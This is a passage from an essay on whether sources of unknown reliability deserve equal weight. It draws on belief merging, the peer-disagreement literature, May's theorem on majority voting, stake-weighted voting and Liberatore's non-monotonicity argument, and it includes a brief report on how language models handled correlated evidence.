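A reliability profile assigns a weight to every source. If two sources are equally reliable, only the profile [1, 1] is correct. Liberatore represents unknown reliability by the set of all profiles, which includes [1, 1], [2, 1], [1, 2] and [100, 1]. A person who is indifferent over profiles also assigns them probabilities, giving [2, 1] the same probability as [1, 2]. This is like being indifferent between the two hypotheses about the urn. Assuming the profile [1, 1], however, is like pretending that the urn contains 20 balls of each colour.

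Suppose two sensors report whether a pipe is leaking, and a leak is as likely as not. One sensor is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, whether or not there is a leak, and their errors are independent. Nobody knows which sensor is which. Since their average reliability is 75%, someone might treat both as 75% reliable.

The sensors agree when both are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, whichever sensor is better. For two sensors that are each 75% reliable, it would be 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Treating the sensors as equal gives the wrong probability of agreement, as it gave the wrong probability of a match for the urn. It also makes agreement seem less informative than it is. When the actual sensors agree, they are right with probability 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93, compared with 0.90 for two equal sensors.

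If the sensors disagree, someone who doesn't know which is better and someone who thinks they are equally reliable will both consider each sensor equally likely to be right. Suppose an engineer then inspects the pipe and finds that Sensor A was right. For the first person, the probability that A is the better sensor becomes (0.9 × 0.4)/(0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 6/7. The probability that A will be right next time rises from 0.75 to about 0.86, and for B it falls to about 0.64. Someone certain that both are 75% reliable would attribute the result to chance and keep both estimates at 75%. Popper's penny showed the same contrast between an untested coin and a thoroughly tested one.

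We can even be sure that sources are not equally reliable while having no idea which is better. In one of Liberatore's examples, a cardiologist, a pulmonologist and an allergist disagree about a patient. If the symptoms come from heart disease, the cardiologist is probably right about everything, including the breathing problems, and the same goes for the other two if the cause lies in their fields. This gives us a reason to reject equal reliability, even if we can't justify favouring any of the three.

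Being indifferent over profiles doesn't remove the partition problem. Symmetry requires [2, 1] and [1, 2] to be equally probable, but it doesn't determine the probability of [1, 1]. If we list three possibilities, that A is better, that B is better and that they are equal, each gets probability 1/3. If we treat reliability as a continuous quantity and spread our belief evenly over it, the probability of exact equality is zero. As with the cube factory, our ignorance gives us no reason to prefer either description. The sensor example avoided this problem only because it fixed the two reliabilities in advance.

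### How many sources are there?

Anyone who gives sources equal weight must first decide what counts as one source, and that decision can reverse the result. Suppose ten websites report that a bridge is closed, all copying the story from one news agency, while two drivers who don't know each other report that they have just crossed it. Equal weighting favours the closure by ten to two if each website counts as a source, but favours the drivers by two to one if the websites count together as a single source.

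The answer here depends on who copied from whom, not on our ignorance of how reliable the websites and drivers are. Some cases may fall between copying and independent reporting, since some of the websites might have made their own phone call before publishing.

For numerical estimates, there is a formula for such cases. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite it from earlier work on combining forecasts. If the errors of k reports are normally distributed with the same variance, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the reports are together worth

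k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten reports are worth 10 if ρ is 0, about 5.3 if it is 0.1, about 1.8 if it is 0.5, and 1 if they are all copies. With a correlation of 0.5, even a million reports are worth less than two independent ones.

Shao and colleagues also calculated what repeated reports are worth for yes-or-no questions. In their set-up, each of two sources issues three reports, and every report is right with a probability of 0.65. They varied how strongly the errors within a source were correlated. When all three reports from a source agree, they are worth this many independent reports:

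| Correlation within the source | Worth of three agreeing reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 |
| 1 | 1.000 |

Counting every report once is therefore correct only in the first row, and counting every source once is correct only in the last. The individual reports are equally reliable in every row, so even knowing that they are equally reliable is not enough to determine how much they should count together.

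The experiment instructed language models to count each source once. The prompts stated the reliability and the correlation, so the answers could be compared with the exact correct probability. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their mean squared distance from the correct probability increased by 0.044. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction increased this distance by about 0.03 when the errors were independent and reduced it by about 0.03 when the reports were copies. Telling someone to ignore repeated sources is therefore good advice only if the repetitions add little.

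### The equal weight view of peer disagreement

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in which you are one of the sources. If someone as good as you at judging a question disagrees with you about it, how far should you change your mind?

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five people splitting a restaurant bill. He calculates that each share is $43, and his friend gets $45. They have often done this before, and when they disagreed, they were right equally often. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen concludes that he should now consider the two answers about equally likely. Similarly, he considers two meteorologists who have the same data and equally good records. One puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%, and Christensen concludes that each should move towards the other's estimate.

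These examples include good evidence of equal reliability. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a general argument for what he calls the equal weight view. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races without learning the results, and you initially think you are equally good at it. If you could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever you disagreed, after a hundred disagreements you would expect to have been right in about seventy. You would conclude that you were the better judge, even though you had learned only that you often disagreed. Elga finds this absurd, so he thinks you should be 50% confident each time.

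The argument convincingly shows that disagreement alone gives us no reason to prefer either of two sources when we don't know which is more reliable. But it assumes that you already consider your friend as good a judge as you are. Elga separates the question of how competent an adviser is from the question of what to do with the adviser's opinion once you have judged their competence, and he offers no substantive answer to the first. His view also covers advisers you regard as better or worse than yourself, and their opinions don't get equal weight.

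Even if you initially consider a friend as reliable as you are, the details of a disagreement can justify giving your own answer more weight. If you calculate that your share of a modest bill is $28 and your friend says $280, you can remain confident in your answer. Before doing the sum, you would have expected to be right if your friend's answer seemed absurd to you, and Elga's rule is to use that earlier conditional probability.

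Whether two sources count as equally good depends on the definition. Philosophers usually define an epistemic peer as someone who has the same evidence and is equally intelligent, careful and unbiased. On Elga's definition, you count someone as a peer on a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. The two sensors meet his condition even though one is certainly better than the other, because we don't know which. Elga's definition therefore covers both known equality and symmetric ignorance. If you have no opinion about how likely each of you is to be mistaken, you don't count the other person as a peer, because having no opinion is different from thinking the probabilities are equal.

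Elga argues that his equal weight view doesn't require people to give up every controversial opinion. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and many related questions, such as whether humans have souls. To judge Beth's competence fairly, Ann would have to set aside her own views on all of these. Elga argues that there would then be no fact about how reliable Ann considers Beth, so the equal weight view doesn't settle how much weight Ann should give Beth's opinion.

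The view also faces the problem of the ten websites. If 99 people whom you count as peers have all reached a different answer from yours, Elga thinks their opinion should far outweigh yours, provided they reached it independently.

The equal weight view has proved difficult to state in exact mathematics. In *What is the “Equal Weight View”?*, Jehle and Fitelson (2009) show that the most obvious formulations conflict with Bayesian principles, and that those which avoid the conflict are not necessarily attractive. In *A Pragmatic Argument against Equal Weighting*, Nissan-Rozen and Spectre propose a minimal practical condition on giving another person's opinion at least as much weight as your own, and argue that the view cannot satisfy it. After critics had declared conciliationism untenable, Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, defended its broader idea that peers who disagree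 should move their opinions towards each other.

### Equally reliable by which measure?

Whether two people are equally reliable can also depend on how one measures reliability. Lam (2013), in *Calibrated probabilities and the epistemology of disagreement*, compares two rules for people who express their beliefs as probabilities. Equal Weight tells you to give your peer's probability as much weight as your own, and Stay the Course tells you to keep your own. He uses two measures of reliability:

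- **Calibration.** Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.
- **The Brier score.** Like Pettigrew's measure of inaccuracy, this uses squared distances from the truth, here averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better.

Lam finds that when reliability is measured by calibration, peers are common and Equal Weight generally makes you less reliable than Stay the Course. When it is measured by the Brier score, peers are much rarer, but Equal Weight always makes you more reliable.

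Suppose that it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. Another gives 100% on every day when it rains and 0% on every day when it doesn't. Both are perfectly calibrated, so they are peers by that measure, but not by Brier score, which is 0.25 for the first and 0 for the second. If they average their forecasts, they give 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days. The average is not calibrated, because it rains every time they give 75% and never when they give 25%.

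For people who do have equal Brier scores, the advantage of averaging follows from a little algebra. If two people forecast p and q, the squared error of their average is

the mean of their two squared errors − (p − q)²/4.

If Christensen's meteorologists give rain a 55% and a 45% chance and it rains, their squared errors are 0.2025 and 0.3025, with a mean of 0.2525. The average of their forecasts, 50%, has a squared error of 0.25. So if two people have equal scores over many forecasts, the average of their forecasts scores better than either person, unless they always gave the same forecasts.

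The Brier score is a better guide than calibration to whom to trust. Foster and Hart point out in *Calibeating* that forecasters can always make their calibration errors as small as they like, even without any expertise. The Brier score adds to the calibration score a refinement score, which measures how well a forecaster separates occasions when something happens from those when it doesn't. In the example, refinement distinguishes the perfect forecaster from the one who always says 50%. Lam's result for calibration is therefore a weak objection to equal weights. But his result for the Brier score applies to people who are known to have equal scores, and we don't know that sources of unknown reliability have equal scores.

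### Having no reason to prefer either side

People in real disputes rarely have evidence that they are equally reliable. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, argues that people seldom have the same evidence on any complicated question, and seldom know enough about each other's record to judge that they reason equally well. He imagines two philosophers who disagree about free will even though, unlike most people, they read the same articles, attend the same conferences and keep matching logs of their hours of study.

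King finds it hard to see how you can rationally keep your belief if your opponent has different evidence or methods and you have no reason to think yours are better. In his view, then, not knowing which side is better may threaten a belief just as learning that both sides are equally good would.

Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, rejects the idea that people whose reliability is unknown should be treated as equally reliable. Suppose you think an ice jam is causing a leak in your office ceiling, and a stranger thinks it isn't. You have lived in old houses in Massachusetts. The stranger may be a Californian who has never seen snow, or may come from Wisconsin and know more about ice than you do. You can't conclude that you are better placed to judge, or that you are equally well placed. Similarly, if all you know about two people is that they are human and have radically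 different worldviews, Vavova thinks you should have no confidence at all that they are equally likely to be right about anything.

She compares two principles for deciding when to change your mind. Each asks you to assess the other person without relying on your view of the disputed question:

- **No Independent Reason.** You must move towards the other person's view unless you have good reason to think that you are more likely to be right.
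- **Good Independent Reason.** You must move towards it if you have good reason to think that the other person is at least as likely to be right as you are.

The two principles usually give the same result when you have good evidence about the other person, but they can give different results when you have none. Vavova imagines that you meet Zelda, who disagrees with you about everything. Once you set aside every disputed belief, you have none left from which to argue that you are more likely to be right, so the No Independent Reason principle would require you to doubt all your beliefs. Vavova rejects it for that reason and accepts the other principle. She thinks disagreement should count against a belief only when it is evidence of a mistake, which requires some positive reason to respect the other person's judgement.

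Vavova's argument supports the distinction between unknown and equal reliability, since lacking a reason to trust yourself more isn't a reason to think the other person equally good. It doesn't fully answer King, because few opponents are like Zelda. In most disagreements the two sides share a great deal, and you could demand a reason for preferring your own view without having to doubt everything else. Vavova also accepts that her principle doesn't entitle you to go on believing as before. When there is too little evidence about the other person, the principle doesn't settle how you should respond, and you need a wider theory of rationality.

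This leaves people in the mayor's position with a harder problem than the one Vavova discusses. A person who disagrees with a stranger about a leak already has an opinion and may be able to keep it, but the mayor had no view of his own about the subsoil. If he had refused to assume that his experts were equally reliable, he would still have needed some way to use their reports before the landslide.

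## Why equal weights are defended for preferences

Suppose the mayor's town had to choose between a playground and a car park. The mayor could hold a vote and count each resident once, without asking how reliable the residents are. Few people would accuse him of making an unwarranted assumption. Liberatore accepts that we may assume equal reliability when reliability is unknown for preferences, but not for beliefs.

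His reason is that merging preferences aims to best reflect a group's collective opinion, and that people commonly want every member to have the same weight in it. The formal version of this requirement is called anonymity.

### Anonymity and May's theorem

A voting rule is anonymous if its result stays the same when voters swap their votes. If Ann votes for the playground and Ben for the car park, the result must be the same as if they had voted the other way round. The rule may depend on how many people voted for each option, but not on which people did.

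May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, showed how much follows from this condition when there are two options. Under simple majority, the option with more votes wins, and equal numbers produce a tie. May proved that this is the only rule with all four of these properties:

- **Decisive.** Every possible combination of votes leads to exactly one result, which may be a tie.
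- **Anonymous.** The result stays the same when voters swap their votes.
- **Neutral.** If every voter changes sides, the result changes sides too.
- **Positively responsive.** If an option is winning or tied and a voter moves towards it, that option wins.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes for each option matters. Suppose that the numbers are equal and the playground wins. If everyone changes sides, neutrality requires the car park to win. But the numbers are still equal, so the result should not have changed. Equal numbers must therefore produce a tie. If one more voter moves towards the playground, positive responsiveness makes it the winner, and further votes for it can't reverse this. By neutrality, the same holds for the car park.

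Hansen (2009), in a presentation with the same title as May's article, shows that none of the conditions is redundant. For each one, he gives a rule that breaks it and meets the other three:

| Broken condition | Rule |
|---|---|
| Decisive | Majority decides, but a tie counts as a win for both options |
| Anonymous | Majority decides, but one person's vote counts twice |
| Neutral | One of the options needs two-thirds of the votes |
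| Positively responsive | An option wins only if everyone votes for it, and otherwise there is a tie |

Of May's conditions, unequal weights therefore violate only anonymity. When there are more than two options, the theorem no longer picks out a single rule. Hansen quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that plurality voting and adding up ranks would both meet May's conditions. Both methods still count voters equally.

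May remarked that "a more usual label" for anonymity is equality. Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2021), in *Equitable Voting Rules*, quote this remark and show that a voting rule can treat voters equally without being anonymous. They imagine nine voters in three counties of three. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the three representatives then decide by majority. Voters 1 to 5 support policy A and voters 6 to 9 support policy B. A carries the county of voters 1 to 3 and the county of voters 4 to 6, so it wins. If voters 5 and 9 swap their votes, A still has five supporters but carries only one county and loses.

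This rule is not anonymous, yet no voter has a special role in it, because the counties are interchangeable and so are the voters within each county. A rule that gives everyone the same role can even let a small minority decide. If 100 people sit in a grid of ten rows and ten columns, a rule could let the 19 people in any one row and one column decide for everyone when they all agree. But Bartholdi and colleagues also prove that if every pair of voters must have the same role as every other pair, simple majority is again the only neutral and responsive rule for most large numbers of voters.

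### Equal claims instead of equal reliability

The defence of equal weights for preferences has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The result should represent what the group wants.
2. The members of the group have equal claims on the result.
3. Each member's preference should therefore count equally.

The first premise is about the purpose of the combined result, and the second is a moral claim. The political scientist Robert Dahl, quoted in *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making*, based the moral claim on the judgement that all human beings have equal intrinsic worth. Andrei Marmor argues in *Authority, Equality and Democracy* that fairness requires an equal distribution of political power. The conclusion follows less strictly than it appears to, because the county rule also gives everyone the same role. But a rule that gives one member two votes and everyone else one clearly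 violates the second premise.

Neither premise mentions what anyone knows about the members. The argument gives a reason to treat people alike, whereas the principle of indifference applies when we have no reason to favour one possibility over another. Liberatore blurs this difference a little when he calls equal weights valid for preferences "in lack of information telling otherwise". That makes equality sound like a default that we should give up once we learn more about the members, but much of what we could learn would give us no reason to change the weights.

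Learning that someone is ill-informed or unreliable can be a reason to give their testimony less weight, but not their vote. In Revesz's example of the brawl, nine witnesses blame one man and two blame another. If the jury learns that one of the nine was drunk, it should give that testimony less weight, and if all nine were drunk, it may well believe the other two. Now suppose that eleven residents vote on the playground, and the mayor learns that one of them has not read anything about either plan. He still has to count her vote, even if he can measure exactly how ill-informed she is.

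A jury gives a drunk witness's testimony less weight because it wants to know who started the fight, and her drunkenness makes her testimony worse evidence of that. A voter's preference is part of what the result should represent, not evidence of some further fact that the vote is meant to establish. Her claim to be represented doesn't depend on how much she has read.

Information can still matter if it bears on the second premise. If the mayor learned that one of the eleven lived in another town, he would have a reason to exclude her vote. The weights given to preferences therefore depend on who has a claim on the result and how strong that claim is.

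### When some people have more at stake

Some philosophers deny that claims are usually equal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A person's stakes are how much the decision affects their interests, so merely feeling strongly about an issue doesn't entitle anyone to extra votes.

Suppose a car park would benefit three residents by one unit each and harm a fourth, whose house stands next to it, by five units. Under simple majority rule, the car park wins by three votes to one. If each vote is weighted by the voter's stake, the car park loses by five to three.

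Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version of this result. They measure each person's interests on a scale that may give priority to people who are worse off. For each pair of options, they weight each person's vote by how much the options differ for that person on this scale. If everyone votes in line with their own interests, the weighted majority always prefers the option with the higher total. Since the totals rank the options in order, the method also avoids the paradox in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

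Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept equal votes in national elections because they think all citizens have comparable stakes in them. On their principle, decisions that affect only one area belong to the people who live there, and decisions that affect only one person belong to that person. They think this expresses equal respect better than equal power does. The philosopher Thomas Christiano had argued that equal consideration of people's interests requires equal power over collective matters. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that when stakes differ, equal power lets lesser stakes override greater ones.

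I find this convincing for cases like the car park, but it is hard to apply because someone has to measure the stakes and people have an incentive to exaggerate them. Supporters of weighted voting also disagree about the right weights. Angell and Huseby argue in *The All Affected Principle* that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion faces serious objections, and they defend another way of weighting votes.

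The objection changes the second premise, but the weights still don't depend on reliability. The neighbour gets more votes because the car park would hurt her more, not because she is a better judge of car parks. The method also keeps a kind of anonymity, since the result would be the same if two people swapped both their votes and their stakes.

But ignorance can matter if votes should be proportional to stakes. When nobody knows the stakes, someone might give everyone one vote because there is no reason to think that any person has more at stake than another. That would assume equal stakes, which resembles assuming that sources are equally reliable. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't argue this way about national elections, because they claim that the stakes there really are similar.

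### When votes express beliefs

Votes often depend on beliefs as well as wants. A resident may vote for the car park because she expects it to bring customers to the shops, and she may be wrong.

Predictions and preferences can take the same form. In *Social choice theory, belief merging, and strategy-proofness*, Chopra, Ghose and Meyer describe two sources who advise an investor about three stocks. One predicts that X will rise, Y will stay constant and Z will fall, and the other predicts the reverse. The paper also describes two members of a society who rank three tax policies, one as X, Y, Z and the other as Z, Y, X. The same formal method can combine both pairs of rankings. But the investor will know by the next evening which source was right, while no such test exists for a desire to pay less tax.

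John Stuart Mill argued that votes should be unequal because they express judgements. He proposed giving educated people several votes each because he thought they understood the issues better and were better able to be impartial. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject his scheme, although they support unequal votes for other reasons. Mill's argument treats voters more like witnesses. If an election were only a way of finding out which policy would work best, it would be hard to explain why better-informed people's votes should not count for more.

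One reply is to separate the two questions. Experts can estimate what each plan would do to the shops, and the town can weight each estimate by the expert's record. The residents can then vote on which outcome they want. In practice this works only in part, because a ballot doesn't separate what a voter wants from what she predicts.

Another reply is that equal votes can be justified even if they don't produce the most accurate decision. In *Social Choice Theory*, List distinguishes three arguments for majority rule. May's procedural argument concerns how a rule treats voters and options. An epistemic argument, based on Condorcet's jury theorem, concerns how often the majority is right. A utilitarian argument concerns how often people get what they want. May's argument doesn't depend on why people vote as they do, so it still applies when their votes partly express beliefs, but it gives no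 assurance that the result will be true.

### Rae's argument from not knowing one's side

The utilitarian argument, which goes back to the political scientist Douglas Rae, uses something like the principle of indifference. Suppose a voter gets a utility of 1 when the group's decision matches her vote and 0 otherwise. If each person is equally likely to prefer either of the two options, majority rule gives the members the best chance of getting their way. List calls this result the Rae–Taylor theorem.

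Consider three people who will vote on whether to change a law. Each is equally likely to want the change or oppose it, whatever the others want.

- Under majority rule, a member loses only if both of the others disagree with her. The probability of that is 1/4, so her expected utility is 3/4.
- If a change requires unanimity, she always gets her way when she opposes it, but only a quarter of the time when she wants it. Her expected utility is 5/8.
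- If one member decides alone, that member's expected utility is 1 and the others' is 1/2. Someone who doesn't know which member she will be can expect 2/3.

People who choose a voting rule before they know what they will vote on have no reason to expect to be on one side rather than the other, so it makes sense for them to give each side a probability of 1/2. This indifference is about their own future preferences, not anyone's reliability.

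It can also be mistaken. Suppose that two of the three members always agree with each other and disagree with the third. Each member may still want a change half the time, but the third never gets her way. The calculation above also required the members' preferences to be independent. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh criticises the majoritarian conception of democracy, on which institutions that limit majorities, such as federalism, are departures from democracy. He argues that this conception conflicts with political equality and rests on a mistaken view of power, which fails to explain the inequality that members of persistent minorities face.

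Rae's argument is therefore weakest in the societies where the choice of a voting rule is most controversial. The defence of equal weights doesn't rely on it, though. Once people have voted, majority rule satisfies the larger number whatever the probabilities were, and the argument from equal claims doesn't use probabilities. But a member of a permanent minority can reasonably ask whether giving each person one vote is enough to honour their equal claims.

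### How anonymity entered belief merging

Researchers in belief merging adopted conditions like May's, although the sources they merge may be sensors or databases. Two of Konieczny and Pino Pérez's conditions for reasonable merging, IC3 and IC4, limit the use of unequal weights.

IC3 requires logically equivalent sets of reports to give equivalent results. It is presented as a principle that wording shouldn't matter, but its definition of equivalence also ignores the order of the reports. Everaere and colleagues define equivalence the same way. IC3 therefore implies that the result stays the same when the sources swap reports, which is anonymity.

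Fixed weights of 2 and 1 break this condition. In the worked example with those weights, merging returns what Source 1 reported, so the result changes if the two sources swap reports.

IC4 is the fairness condition that prevents merging from favouring one of two reports when both satisfy the integrity constraints. It goes further than IC3. For example, a rule that always adopted the more specific of two conflicting reports could satisfy IC3, because it would ignore who supplied each report, but it would break IC4 by favouring the more specific one.

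Chopra and colleagues include the reordering condition in their own list. They identify it with anonymity in voting theory and note that it rules out treating some sources as more trustworthy than others. They don't object to merging that takes trust into account, but they think it first requires a sound method for equally reliable sources.

Researchers who applied the anonymity condition from voting to beliefs sometimes carried over the reasons for it too. Everaere and colleagues also discuss judgment aggregation, which combines people's yes-or-no answers to a list of questions. They say that the people should play symmetric roles "for obvious equity reasons". Equity is a good reason if the answers express what members of a committee want, but a poor one if the questions are about landslides. It doesn't apply to sensors at all, because giving a sensor's readings less weight isn't unfair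 to the sensor.

### The pool, the tennis court and the car park

Konieczny and Pino Pérez illustrate their merging methods with an example about what people want. Four co-owners of a block of flats may build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a private car park. The integrity constraint is that building two or more of these will increase the rent significantly.

Owners 1 and 2 want all three and don't care about the rent. Owner 3 wants to build nothing and avoid a rent increase. Owner 4 wants the tennis court and the car park without a rent increase, which the constraint makes impossible.

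The method is the one for merging beliefs. Each owner's wishes become a formula, and the Hamming distance counts how many of the four matters (the three facilities and the rent) would have to change to satisfy that owner. These are the distances for six of the twelve possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Owner 3 | Owner 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, higher rent | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
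| Tennis court and car park, higher rent | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Tennis court only, same rent | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Car park only, same rent | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Pool only, same rent | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Nothing, same rent | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The plain sum selects the outcome with the lowest total, so the owners build everything and the rent goes up. Owners 1 and 2 get all they wanted, and Owner 3 gets nothing.

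Konieczny and Pino Pérez also apply a method called Gmax, which selects the outcome whose most dissatisfied owner is at the smallest distance. Ties are settled by comparing the second-largest distance, and so on. Building everything leaves one owner at a distance of 4. Building only the tennis court, only the car park or only the pool leaves no owner further away than 2. Gmax selects the tennis court and the car park, each on its own, over the pool because they leave fewer owners at a distance of 2.

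Both methods are anonymous and satisfy IC3 and IC4, so equal weights alone don't determine what the owners should build. The owners also have to decide whether to minimise total dissatisfaction or protect the owner who fares worst.

The stakes objection applies here too. If the higher rent would force Owner 3 to move out, the others might agree to count his distances twice. Building everything would then total 9, and the tennis court or the car park alone would total 7, so the sum would select the same outcomes as Gmax.

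Suppose that the four formulas are reports about what a neighbouring block has already built, and that the same constraint is known to hold there. The distances and totals would be the same, but Owner 3's disappointment would no longer matter. If he was the only one who had visited the block, his report should count for more. A compromise would also be harder to defend, because none of the four reports fits a block with only a tennis court and no increase in rent. That outcome may be the fairest decision about what to build, but we would need some other support to conclude that it describes the neighbouring block.

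### Representing a group and finding the truth

Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis distinguish two aims of merging in *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging* (2010). On the synthesis view, merging should produce the set of statements that best represents what the group's members believe. On the epistemic view, it should come as close as possible to the true state of the world. They say earlier research usually took the synthesis view, which helps explain why the same conditions seemed suitable for both beliefs and goals.

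The epistemic view makes sense only for beliefs, because there is no "true goal" for merging to discover. The three authors formalize this difference in a condition called Truth Tracking. Suppose that the sources are independent, all have the same probabilities of including each possible state of the world in their reports, and are each more likely to include the true state than any particular false one. Truth Tracking then requires the probability that merging identifies exactly the true state to approach 1 as the number of sources grows.

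Among methods that treat sources equally, the sum of drastic distances passes this test, but the sum of Hamming distances does not. The Hamming sum can fail, for example, when 100 sources report on three claims that are all false. Of these sources, 25 correctly report that all three are false, and 15 report that all three are true. For each of the three pairs of claims, 20 sources report that only that pair is true.

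The true state is the most common report, so the drastic distance selects it, with a total of 75 against at least 80 for any other state. But 55 of the 100 sources affirm each fact, so the Hamming distance selects the state in which all three facts are true, with a total of 135 against 165 for the true state. This answer is wrong about every fact, and adding more sources that report in the same proportions would not correct it. It is still defensible as a summary of what the sources believe, because it departs from their reports on the fewest points overall.

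Even the methods that pass are guaranteed only for sources with the same probabilities of error. Truth Tracking therefore doesn't justify equal weights for someone like the mayor, who has no idea whether his experts are equally reliable.

The contrast between goals and beliefs is not perfectly sharp. Brighouse and Fleurbaey understand people's interests in terms of human flourishing, which isn't simply what people want. On this view, one option can be better for the group even if nobody realises it, and a vote could be evidence about which option that is. Someone who treats votes as evidence holds something like the epistemic view, and the argument from equal claims no longer determines how much weight each vote should get.

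A synthesis can also be about what people believe. If the mayor wanted to know how many residents believe the hillside is stable, he should count every resident once, including those who know nothing about landslides. He would then have an accurate account of opinion in the town, but he would still have to find out whether the hillside is stable.

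## The argument against equal weights for beliefs

The mayor needed to know whether the hillside was stable, and fairness to his experts was no reason to weight their opinions equally. Liberatore argues that equal weights can even do harm, because they can lead someone who knows nothing about the sources to a firmer conclusion than someone who knows how the sources compare. He supports this with a small numerical example.

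### Three scenarios and two sources

Exactly one of three scenarios, A, B and C, is true. Two sources grade how unlikely each scenario is, from 0 for the most likely to 3 for the least. They disagree completely about A and C, but both consider B fairly likely. Merging again selects the scenario with the lowest weighted total.

| Scenario | First source | Second source | Total with weights 1, 1 | Total with weights 2, 1 |
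|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Someone who knows nothing about the sources' reliability, and therefore weights them equally, selects B alone. Someone who knows that the first source is twice as reliable as the second gets a tie between B and C. If a fact x holds in B but not in C, the first person concludes that x is true and the second can't tell. Liberatore writes that "starting from more information leads to less information". The example is modelled on Popper's penny z, but in Popper's example the extra information changed nothing, whereas here it removes a conclusion.

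Liberatore also proves that any table of grades like this one can arise from ordinary reports merged by Hamming distance. For example, suppose one inspector reports that all three pumps in a factory's north building are running, and another reports that all three pumps in the south building are. We know for certain that only three arrangements are possible:

- **A:** all three south pumps are running and no north pumps.
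- **B:** two pumps are running in each building.
- **C:** all three north pumps are running and no south pumps.

The first inspector is wrong about three pumps in A, one in B and none in C. The second is wrong about none in A, one in B and three in C, so the totals are the same as in the table. Equal weights select B, in which each inspector is wrong about one pump. The fact x could be that at least one south pump is running.

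With weights w₁ and w₂, the totals are 3w₁ for A, w₁ + w₂ for B and 3w₂ for C. B's total is no higher than A's if w₂ is at most 2w₁, and no higher than C's if w₁ is at most 2w₂. B therefore has the lowest total if and only if neither weight is more than twice the other, and it ties for lowest when one is exactly twice the other. Weights of 3 and 2 give totals of 9, 5 and 6, so B wins. Weights of 3 and 1 give 9, 4 and 3, so C wins.

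The mayor's own case has the same structure, since doubling Bialetti's weight turned a win for the stable subsoil into a tie.

### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Knowing that the first source is twice as reliable as the second is strictly more information than knowing nothing about how they compare.
2. Someone who knows this should use weights of 2 and 1, and should conclude only that B or C is true.
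3. If equal weights were the right response to having no information about reliability, someone without it should conclude that B is true.
4. "B is true" is strictly more information than "B or C is true".
5. More information about the sources should never lead to less information about the world.
6. Equal weights are therefore not the right response to having no information about reliability.

Liberatore asserts the first four premises more or less in these words. He never states the fifth, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The first four establish only that the person who knows more concludes less, and we still need a reason to think that this is a problem.

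The third premise describes people who apply the standard merging methods without knowing whether their sources are equally reliable. Konieczny and Pino Pérez restricted those methods to equally reliable sources, so they are not committed to the premise's use of equal weights. The argument therefore also does not challenge the standard theory of merging itself.

### Two ways of telling the example

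Suppose, with the same numbers, that someone first merges the two opinions with equal weights and concludes that B is true. If they later learn that the first source is twice as reliable as the second, their conclusion weakens to "B or C".

Told in this way, the example is open to an easy objection. If someone assumes that the sources are equally reliable and then learns that the ratio is two to one, the news contradicts their assumption, so nobody expects their conclusions to stay the same. One could answer that the person never knew that the sources were equally reliable, so the news contradicted nothing they knew. But then the argument depends on how we describe someone's change of mind.

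Liberatore avoids this by comparing two separate cases. In one, the ratio is known to be two to one, and in the other there is no information about it. Nobody learns or gives up anything, so the argument doesn't have to describe a change of mind. The first premise is also easier to check, because we only have to compare what is known in each case.

The fifth premise is just as necessary when the two cases are separate, though. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic if adding premises can remove conclusions. This is a relation between two sets of premises, whether or not anyone moves from one to the other, and the two cases are an example of it. The objections below do not come from a published reply. A PhilArchive record of Liberatore's article listed no works that cite it, though such records are often incomplete.

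### How much depends on an exact tie

The first premise is true of what the two people know. Knowing that the ratio is two to one rules out every other reliability profile, while complete ignorance rules out none. But the person who uses equal weights calculates with a ratio of one to one, which is as specific as two to one. Different ratios can produce different results, in this case a single winner and a tie. The person who uses equal weights added the extra information in "B is true" by choosing a ratio.

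The second premise is more fragile, because B and C tie only if the ratio is exactly two to one. At 1.9 to one, merging selects B alone, and at 2.1 to one it selects C alone. In general, two scenarios with different grades tie at one ratio at most, while those with the same grades tie at every ratio, including one to one. With two sources, learning their ratio can therefore make the conclusion strictly weaker only if the ratio is one of a few exact values. At other ratios, someone who knows the ratio either agrees with someone who used equal weights or reaches a conclusion that contradicts theirs.

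One could make the example less fragile by supposing that someone knows only that the first source is between 1.5 and 3 times as reliable as the second. Some ratios in this range select B and others select C, so it seems that this person should leave both open. But someone willing to replace complete ignorance with a ratio of one to one would presumably replace the range with a single ratio too. The middle of the range, 2.25, selects C alone. Objecting to this choice assumes that people should not pick one ratio to stand for many, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

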